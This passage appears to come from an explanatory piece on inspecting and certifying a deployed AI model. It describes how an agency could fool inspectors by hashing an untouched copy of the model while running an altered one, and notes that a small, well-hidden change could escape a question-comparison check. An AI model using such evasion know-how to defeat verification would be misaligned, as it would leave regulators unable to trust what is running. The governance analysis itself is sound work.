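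The agency could cheat at this stage by hashing an untouched copy of the file while running an altered one. To make that harder, the inspectors could ask the running model a few hundred harmless questions and have the official compare its answers with those of the delivered version. Further training would probably change some of the answers, but a small, well-hidden change could escape notice. The inspectors can therefore be more confident in their findings at the developer than in those at the agency.

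The inspectors' one-page report to the regulator gives the certificate's number and states that the developer met its duties but that the model in use has changed since the developer tested it. The details go to the committees. When the certificate expires the following March, the deputy director must decide whether to sign again, this time knowing that the committees have read the inspectors' report. If nobody signs, the developer's transparency report is due, with redactions if necessary.
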